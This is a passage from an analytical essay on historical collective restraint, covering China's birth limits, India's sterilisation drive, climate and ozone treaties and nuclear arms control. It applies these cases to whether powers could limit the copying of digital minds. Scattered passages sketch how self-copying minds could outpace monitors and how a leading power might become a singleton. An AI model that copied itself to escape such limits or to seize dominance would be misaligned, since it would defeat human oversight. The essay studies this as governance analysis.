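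Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, replied that Goodkind was doing "spreadsheet demography", using countries too unlike China and projecting to 2060. They noted that even his own figures for 2005, the year the official claim first referred to, were 257 million with Vietnam as the model and 381 million with the 16 countries. They also pointed to Thailand, where fertility fell along a similar but smoother path without coercion. The demographer Zhongwei Zhao, in CEPAR's *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, also objected that Goodkind had not separated the effects of the policy from those of social and economic change.

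Goodkind's best evidence is that China was unusually poor when its fertility fell to 1.5 births per woman. Its income per head was about $2,900 at the time. Thailand's was more than three times as high when it reached the same rate, and Taiwan's was over $27,000. The most likely explanation is that coercion made fertility fall perhaps two or three decades earlier than it otherwise would have. Births did not recover after 2016, which fits this explanation, although a generation that grew up with one-child families may also have learned to want them.

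### India's sterilisation drive

India tried coercion for less than two years. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, took up sterilisation as a personal cause. State governments set quotas, and teachers, policemen and clerks had to bring in enough people to meet them or lose pay. Some states withheld housing, loans or licences from men with three children who refused a vasectomy. In the village of Uttawar, near Delhi, police rounded up the men and took them for the operation.

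Doctors sterilised more than eight million people, most of them men, in the year to March 1977, about three times as many as the year before. A government inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations.

Gandhi then called an election and lost her own seat. Her party lost power for the first time since independence and did worst in the northern states, where the drive had been harshest. Voters had other reasons to be angry about the emergency, but sterilisation was the part that directly affected ordinary families. The number of operations fell below a million the next year. Later governments renamed the programme "family welfare" and relied mainly on sterilising women, often in return for payment. India's fertility rate has since fallen to about two without another coercive national campaign.

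### Falling fertility without an agreement

Most countries never limited births by law, and their fertility fell too. Inter Press Service gives a world rate of 5.3 births per woman in 1963. By 1990 it was 3.31, and the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts it at 2.25. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, or slightly more where many children die. Of 237 countries and areas, 131 are below that level, and they contain 68 per cent of the world's people, according to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*

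The UN expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. These are its latest projections, and Our World in Data expects the next update in July 2027.

The peak could come much sooner. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that world fertility had probably just dropped below replacement and that population would peak in 2056 (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). They cautioned that the exact year of the drop is uncertain, because the margin of error in birth statistics is larger than the gap between fertility and replacement.

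Birth rates fell without a treaty, mostly because couples wanted fewer children. As countries grew richer, more children survived, schooling made each child more expensive, and women with education and paid work gave up more by having another baby. Contraception made it easier for couples to have the smaller families they wanted, and governments and foreign donors often helped to supply it.

Hardin assumed that people left to themselves would have more children than was good for everyone else. Where parents want small families, nobody needs to restrain them, and a couple who stop at two lose nothing if their neighbours have six. The fall in fertility therefore shows that a feared population explosion can fade when people come to want fewer children, not that billions of people can hold back for the common good.

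### Whether the fall can last

Hardin's argument about conscience also applies to contraception. If most people choose small families and a few don't, the few should eventually take over.

The Hutterites, a Christian sect of communal farmers, were for a time the best example. About 400 of them settled on the North American plains in the 1870s, and by 1950 there were some 8,500. Married women had around ten children each. The colony owned everything and raised every child from common funds, so parents had little financial reason to stop having children. Their numbers doubled about every 16 years. At that pace, they would have grown from 8,500 to today's world population in roughly 330 years. But their families have since shrunk by about half. Land for new colonies became expensive, and women began to marry later and stop having children sooner.

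Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, applied the same reasoning to whole countries. Twin and family studies suggest that genes account for between 20 and 40 per cent of the variation in how many children people have in modern societies. Collins and Page took 30 per cent and put it into an equation that breeders use for cattle and crops:

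Δf = (h² ÷ g) × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and Δf is its change over five years. The heritability h² is 0.3, and g is the number of five-year steps in a generation, set at six. The remaining term, θ, is the average number of children in the family a child comes from. It is larger than f because large families contribute more children to this average. If one woman has one child and another has three, f is 2, but the four children come from families of 1, 3, 3 and 3, so θ is 2.5.

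Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes θ exactly one more than f. Apart from random variation, fertility then rises by 0.05 every five years, or 0.3 per generation, whatever its starting level. A country at 1.5 would return to 2.1 in sixty years.

The model replaced the UN's assumption that fertility in low-fertility countries settles around a long-term average. This raised projected world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and the projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. Projected fertility rose to 2.46 in Europe and 2.67 in North America. The estimated chance that world population would stabilise this century fell below 5 per cent.

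Some direct evidence of the effect comes from Danes born in 1968 and 1969. The 8.8 per cent who had at least four siblings had produced 15.1 per cent of the group's children by the end of 1994. The group was then in its mid-twenties, so part of the difference may come from people with many siblings having children earlier.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, objected that fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too. It was falling in all but two of the 48 mostly developing countries they studied. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and fertility was falling in every group. Religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but the number has dropped at about the same rate for both. If its fertility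 falls far enough, a group can shrink even as its share of the population grows.

Their other objection is that children leave. Suppose 1,000 women in a high-fertility group have 1,200 daughters, but only 80 per cent of the daughters keep their mothers' habits. The next generation of high-fertility women numbers 960. In general, such a group declines without recruits from outside if

p × F < 1

where F is the number of daughters per woman and p is the share who stay. Recruits may not be enough to save it. In Arenberg and colleagues' full example, other women have a third of a daughter each, and a quarter of those daughters join the high-fertility group. The whole population still shrinks by about 1 per cent per generation.

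Events since 2018 favour the critics. Collins and Page's equation predicts that fertility will rise steadily in countries that have finished the move to small families, but it has mostly kept falling. The world rate is already close to the level they projected for the end of the century. 红星新闻's *新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's paper, says that the long-term trend was still downward in 219 countries and areas, with no clear sign of levelling off in any. Selection for higher fertility is probably occurring, but for now culture is changing faster. The outcome over many centuries depends on whether each new generation keeps abandoning its parents' habits, which nobody knows.

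### From births to copies

China showed that a determined state can limit reproduction across a population of a billion, but it had to put monitors in every village and workplace and punish parents severely, and some families still hid their children. The effect was also small compared with the growth that copying would allow. By Goodkind's figure of 520 million, 45 years of birth limits left the population 28 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is less than half a doubling, which minds that doubled every week would make up in a little over three days.

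Chinese officials had time to enforce birth limits because a pregnancy lasts nine months and is hard to conceal, and a child needs many years to grow up and have children of its own. They could miss a birth and fine the parents later without losing control of the total. Copying a digital mind, by contrast, would be fast and invisible.

China's leaders also had reason to act alone, because they believed that fewer births would make the country richer and stronger. No rival could have overtaken China in a few months by raising its birth rate. India abandoned its drive because of voters, again without pressure from a faster-growing competitor. Neither case shows whether a state would keep such a limit while a rival's population doubled every few weeks.

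The forces that have kept high-fertility groups in check would be weaker among digital minds. Human children cost their parents money, whereas a copy could start earning immediately. Children also grow up to disagree with their parents, which is why p in Arenberg and colleagues' condition can be well below 1. A copy begins with the original's opinions, so p would start close to 1 and Hardin's argument about conscience would apply almost exactly. Copies might change their minds later, but in a lineage that doubled every week, the number of willing copiers would fall only if more than half lost the willingness to copy each week.

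## The ozone layer and greenhouse gases

Since the 1980s, governments have tried to limit two kinds of pollution that spread through the whole atmosphere. They have almost ended production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while greenhouse gas emissions remain near a record high. Both efforts involved nearly every country, with no authority above them, so comparing them helps show what makes a large agreement last.

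### Why only three countries stay in

In the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett modeled treaties that countries are free to leave. Such a treaty lasts only if no member would do better outside it.

In a model with ten identical countries, each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, however much they have already cut. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds the 1 it gets back. Treaty members also count the benefit to each other. If there are k members, a unit is worth k to the group, so each member cuts k units.

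| Members | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

If all ten countries join, each gets a payoff of 50, compared with 9.5 when nobody cooperates. But a country that leaves gets 81.5, because it still benefits from most of the others' cuts while making few of its own. Countries keep leaving until three members remain. The ten countries then cut a total of 16 units, compared with 10 with no treaty and 100 with full cooperation.

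The limit doesn't depend on there being ten countries. A member that leaves cuts k − 1 fewer units. Each of the k − 1 remaining members also cuts one unit less, because it no longer takes the leaver's interests into account. The leaver therefore loses 2(k − 1) in benefits and saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. It stays only if the saving is no greater than the loss, which simplifies to

k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0

This holds only when k is between 1 and 3. As a treaty grows, it requires more of each member, and the saving from leaving grows faster than the loss. Small changes to the assumptions don't raise the limit much. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) cites a proof that the limit is four members if each further cut also brings less benefit than the last.

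Members could try to hold a larger treaty together by threatening to abandon it if anyone left. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows why this threat can work between two countries and fail among three. Suppose an emissions cut costs a country 4 and is worth 3 to every country, including itself. Two countries that both make the cut get a net 2 each. If one stops, the other would lose 1 by carrying on, so it stops too, and the threat is believable. Three countries get 5 each. If one stops, the other two still get 2 each by carrying on and would get nothing by stopping, so the third country knows they will carry on and can safely stop.

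A very large treaty can hold if every member is needed to make it worthwhile. In another of Barrett's examples, an emissions cut costs the country making it 149 and is worth 1 to each of 150 countries. If one country defects, the others no longer gain anything by continuing, so their threat to stop is believable. But even full cooperation leaves each country only 1 better off. Barrett concludes that countries find it hardest to cooperate when they have most to gain from it. If two powers agreed to limit copying, each could hold the other to the agreement by threatening to resume, but that threat might not work among two hundred powers.

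Many real treaties have far more than three members. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* gives an average of 25 for environmental agreements. They may be large because they require little of their members, but Harstad also offers a more hopeful explanation. Suppose a treaty limits emissions but lets each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. If a member leaves, the others may sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Short agreements discourage investment, because a country that already has clean energy can expect to be asked for larger cuts in the next round. The lower investment would also hurt the country that left, which gives members more reason to stay.

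### How the Montreal Protocol kept its members

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and release chlorine that destroys the ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the layer over Antarctica every spring. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol that industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They soon changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996, or by 2010 in developing countries.

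The main producers had strong reasons of their own to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1987 that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would still have gained about $1.4 trillion if it had cut its own CFCs and no other country had. Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. In his model, a treaty among them therefore added little, which made it easy to sustain.

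Companies could also replace CFCs. The largest producer, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and firms with its expertise were well placed to sell the substitutes.

The harder task was to bring in poorer countries, which had less money to spend on the problem and wanted cheap refrigerators. Factories could also have moved to countries outside the treaty. The protocol dealt with both problems through trade restrictions. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also threatened to ban goods made with CFCs, but never had to.

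*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) explains why other countries believed these threats. Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them, but members had an interest in enforcing this one because they feared that production would move abroad and undo their own cuts. When Russia, itself a member, warned in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline, the other members let it know that they might restrict its trade. Russia also received foreign money to close its CFC factories, which it did in 2000.

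A trade ban works on a country that needs the members' markets. It would work less well against a power whose digital workforce doubled every week, since that power's economy might soon be larger than all the members' economies combined.

In 1990 the industrial countries set up a fund to pay for the switch to substitutes in developing countries. They promised $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty. Both had joined by 1992, and the fund has since received more than $4 billion. Barrett thinks the payments also made the trade bans seem fair, because the bans no longer punished poor countries for being unable to afford the substitutes. But because the fund benefited everyone, each rich country was now tempted to let the others pay for it.

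Every country has joined the protocol. According to the magazine Geographical, they have phased out over 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. The UN's weather agency, the WMO, expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, and the next full report is due at the end of 2026.

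The ozone layer may take longer to recover because manufacturers are still allowed to use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators exempted this use because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that more is leaking. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

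The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting chemical as it did in 2000.

### Who was making CFC-11?

The treaty's most serious known case of cheating involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of it, and scientists expected emissions to keep falling slowly as old buildings and refrigerators leaked what they still held. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a NOAA scientist, and his colleagues reported that annual emissions had instead risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes, since 2012, probably because someone was making the gas again.

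Measurements from remote stations showed that CFC-11 was entering the air, but not exactly where it came from. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached foam makers in China, and 18 companies admitted using the gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternative and worked well.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source using measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island, which both receive air from the Chinese mainland. They used weather models to work out where the air had been before it reached each station. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Much of the world was too far from any station for them to tell where the rest came from.

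China's government inspected foam factories and shut down illegal production. Annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, roughly to their level before the rise. Scientists expect the episode to delay the ozone layer's recovery by a few years at most.

The protocol relies on figures that governments report, as the whaling commission did when the Soviet Union hid its catch. The CFC-11 makers were caught because scientists outside that system could measure the gas, and because China chose to act once the evidence was public. But the cheating went on for about five years before anyone announced it, which would be far too slow for a limit on minds whose number could double every week.

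Another such case may become harder to detect. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO has warned scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

### Kyoto's targets and missing penalties

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

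Kyoto had nothing like Montreal's trade restrictions. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. But each country negotiated its own next target and could refuse to accept one. Barrett complained in 1999 that the negotiators had spent their effort on setting limits and given little thought to how to enforce them.

The United States signed but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it, let its emissions rise far above its target, and withdrew in 2011. Its environment minister said that staying in would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second commitment period. The countries that stayed in formally met their targets, some by buying credits from others. The former communist countries met theirs easily because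 their industries had collapsed before the treaty was written. World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

The Montreal and Kyoto protocols differed partly in how well they served national interests. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States accepted the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of the costs and benefits it expected from each. In a reply published with the article, Daniel Magraw argues that Sunstein understates how much ozone depletion and climate change differ as problems, and that governments may act on climate for reasons other than costs and benefits.

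A few dozen factories made CFCs, while almost everything people buy involves some greenhouse gas emissions. Barrett doubted that trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's could work for the climate, because officials would have to calculate the emissions from making each imported product. The European Union has since tried a narrower version, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods, which applies from 2026. The charge protects EU manufacturers from competitors that pay nothing for their emissions, but it falls well short of a general penalty for staying out of a climate treaty.

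### Paris lets countries set their own targets

The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and calls for efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government chooses its own target and is supposed to submit a more ambitious one every five years. A country that misses its target faces no penalty, and the committee that reviews compliance may not punish anyone.

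*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) describes the shift from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement as a move from a deep, narrow agreement to a broad, shallow one. Asking less of each country can attract enough extra members to do more good overall. Nearly every country joined Paris, including China and India.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, and it took effect in November 2020. President Joe Biden rejoined three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. The first departure didn't lead other members to leave, but they had no way to penalize the United States for it.

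By October 2026 the UN Environment Programme had concluded that the world could no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. Its findings appear in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. To keep peak warming to between 1.7 and 1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Their pledges, if kept in full, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent. Existing policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and the pledges would lower this to 2.6°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

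Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will probably fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Much of the fall comes from oil, after the conflict in Iran disrupted supplies. Emissions fell in China, the United States and the European Union but rose by 4.4 per cent in India. Global carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, rose from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

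Governments have made more progress on one family of greenhouse gases, hydrofluorocarbons, by amending the Montreal Protocol. Many companies had replaced CFCs with these gases, which don't deplete the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed in Kigali to phase them down, with payments for poorer countries and trade restrictions on non-members from 2033. WMO counts 164 ratifications and expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

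### Did countries hold back, or did clean energy get cheap?

Defenders of the Paris Agreement point out that the outlook has improved. When countries adopted it, the UN Environment Programme projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and it now projects 2.8°C. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. Total carbon dioxide emissions rose by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before.

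Much of this improvement required little restraint. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, and a country that builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest source of power gives up nothing and would build it even if its neighbours burned coal. China, which accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles avoid worldwide, also wanted to lead new industries and import less oil.

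But German households helped pay for solar panels when they were expensive. From 2000, a surcharge on their electricity bills supported renewable power, and the resulting demand helped manufacturers cut costs for everyone. The households made a sacrifice for a shared benefit, although it began under a national law 15 years before the Paris Agreement. Some governments have also limited emissions directly. Power stations and factories under the European Union's emissions cap released about half as much in 2024 as in 2005, and the UN Environment Programme finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions.

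Nobody can say exactly how much of the lower projection is due to the Paris Agreement. The agreement probably encouraged governments to adopt policies and investors to expect a market for clean energy. Its direct effect on countries that would rather burn more fossil fuel looks small, since they can set weak targets, miss them or leave. Solar, wind and electric vehicles met two-thirds of the growth in energy demand in 2026, but the Global Carbon Project finds that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough to bring a lasting fall in fossil carbon dioxide emissions.

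Cheap substitutes helped in both cases because they gave people cold food or electric light with less pollution. Copying minds may have no such substitute, because a power that copies its workers wants the extra workers themselves. Machines that did the same work without being minds could remove the reason to copy, but they could also take the jobs that existing minds need to pay for their hardware.

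## Nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms are a harder test of collective restraint than emissions, and a closer parallel to limits on copying, because a country that gives up a weapon might expose itself to conquest. Cutting emissions may make energy more expensive, but it doesn't carry that risk. Nuclear arms are also a rare case in which one power had a revolutionary technology to itself for several years.

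### The Baruch Plan

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and had no nuclear rival until August 1949. During those four years it offered to give up the bomb if certain conditions were met.

In March 1946 a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the State Department that inspectors alone could not stop countries from making bombs in secret. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the group's alternative, a United Nations agency called the Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every mine and factory that could contribute to a bomb. Governments could still have power stations, using fuel from the Authority. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead in making bombs if the system collapsed.

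The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, so finding anyone else running one would be enough to prove a violation. Baruch wanted swift punishment, but the UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto action against itself. He insisted that no veto should protect violators, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. The Authority would have resembled a singleton confined to one technology.

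Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

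Each proposal would have left the other side vulnerable during the transition. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, while American factories went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States within months and given it no reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

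The quarrel over the veto mattered less than Baruch thought. Wallace pointed out that if one country broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it whatever the Security Council decided.

Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to accept these risks. Many American officials saw the bomb as a substitute for the large army they had just sent home, and one war plan assumed the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed to building a bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the project. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the talks.

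### Why the monopoly did not become world rule

If a decisive lead in technology lets one power become a singleton, the United States of the late 1940s looks like the obvious candidate. Several prominent people urged it to use its advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that a far more destructive war would follow sooner or later once both sides had the bomb. He wanted the United States to bring about a world government by threatening war while it alone had the weapon. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum threatening to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. In his book on the monopoly, which Blackwell reviews in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, the political scientist George Quester also counts the mathematician John von Neumann and General Curtis LeMay among the advocates of preventive war.

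The United States lacked the means to carry out such a threat. It had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. A team of 39 needed about two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them. American planners also knew too little about the Soviet Union to choose targets well. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in the meantime, and Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have stayed for at least a year.

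American leaders also had little wish to attack. Voters were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. Officials underestimated Soviet progress, so they felt no urgency, and many believed that alliances and economic aid would contain the Soviet Union. Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Gentile, a military historian, finds that the idea of preventive war did influence American planning, but leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against a strong national ideal of never striking first.

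Quester doubts that even a successful attack would have solved the problem of nuclear weapons for good. A defeated country could have restarted its weapons program once the occupiers left, and other countries could have built bombs too, so the victor would have had to police the world indefinitely.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that the first country to acquire a revolutionary weapon does not necessarily rule the world. It is weaker evidence about how a country with a decisive lead would act, because the United States could not have conquered the Soviet Union without losses it was unwilling to accept. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and still did not attack, but by then Soviet bombs could have destroyed cities in allied countries.

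The pace of production also mattered. The American stockpile took about twelve years to grow from 13 bombs to more than 10,000, which gave the Soviet Union time to build its own. Future minds that could copy themselves every week would leave a rival almost no time to respond.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Governments responded with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, which opened for signature in 1968. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to help anyone else build a bomb. All other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

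The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that these members don't turn civilian material into bombs. Members declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare those records with what they find on site. Seals and cameras help them monitor the material between visits. The agency aims to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. For years it concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret weapons programme. Many countries have since given the agency wider rights to look for undeclared work.

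Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The warhead numbers below are estimates for early 2026 from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, since updated), and they include retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| Country | First test | Position under the NPT | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | Recognised nuclear power | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | Recognised nuclear power | 5,042 |
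| China | 1964 | Recognised nuclear power | 620 |
| France | 1960 | Recognised nuclear power | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Recognised nuclear power | 225 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 |
| Israel | None announced | Never joined | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 | 60 |

Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on a powerful ally instead. The United States promised to defend Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO. When it discovered that South Korea and Taiwan were working towards bombs in the 1970s, it used their dependence on American support to make them stop. A weaker promise failed to protect Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s after Russia, the United States and Britain had promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded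 the rest of the country in 2022. Doubts about American protection are now growing. Germany and several other European states want to be protected by French or British nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace institute's yearbook.

### How much credit the treaty deserves

The difference between nine nuclear powers and the 15 or 20 that Kennedy feared doesn't measure the treaty's effect, because a forecast doesn't show what would otherwise have happened. The claim that China's one-child policy prevented 400 million births relies on a forecast in the same mistaken way. Early nuclear forecasts relied heavily on which countries would be able to build a bomb, and many of those countries had no pressing reason to want one. Sweden had a serious weapons programme but had largely abandoned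 it by the time it signed the treaty.

The treaty's good record among its members is also partly due to which countries joined. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. North Korea joined, then left when membership interfered with its weapons program. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

Still, the spread of nuclear weapons slowed sharply. Five countries tested their first bomb in the nineteen years to 1964, and only three have done so in the 62 years since. South Africa built six bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors then checked its account against the remaining material and records. Such checks are useful to neighbours that suspect each other of wanting a bomb, since either might build one only out of fear. The treaty probably helped most with countries like these, which would rather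 go without if their rivals did too. It did little to stop governments that felt threatened and had no dependable ally. Nobody knows how many more countries would have nuclear weapons without the treaty, but alliances probably did at least as much to limit their spread.

### Limits on the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons mainly where each could see what the other was doing. In 1963 they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which instruments could detect from abroad. They did not ban underground tests, because a small explosion could look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Both sides moved their tests underground, so the agreement reduced radioactive fallout without stopping the development of new weapons.

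The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, led in 1972 to a freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, which satellites could count. A companion treaty restricted missile defences, because a country that could shoot down most of an attack would give its rival a reason to build more missiles. But the freeze did not limit warheads, and their number kept rising because engineers had learned to put several on one missile. A limit on computers might fail in a similar way if better software allowed each machine to run more minds.

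The United States and the Soviet Union accepted deeper limits at the end of the Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases. In 1991 the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. Two months later President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, soon made similar promises.

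The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by 83 per cent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 now. Most of the fall took place in the 1990s, although Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often credit recent arms control agreements. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and neither it nor the United States still expected to fight the war for which they had built so many weapons. The treaties gave each country a way to make cuts it increasingly wanted and to check that the other was making them too.

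The cuts were also fairly safe. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after any attack, further warheads add little to its security, so it can give up thousands and still deter its enemies. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which more AI would add little military value. A power whose income came from copying digital workers would likewise keep gaining from each copy that earned more than it cost.

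### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, its main limits for each country were 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

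Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits while the two countries worked on a replacement. Donald Trump turned him down, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. By August the governments were not talking at all, according to Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

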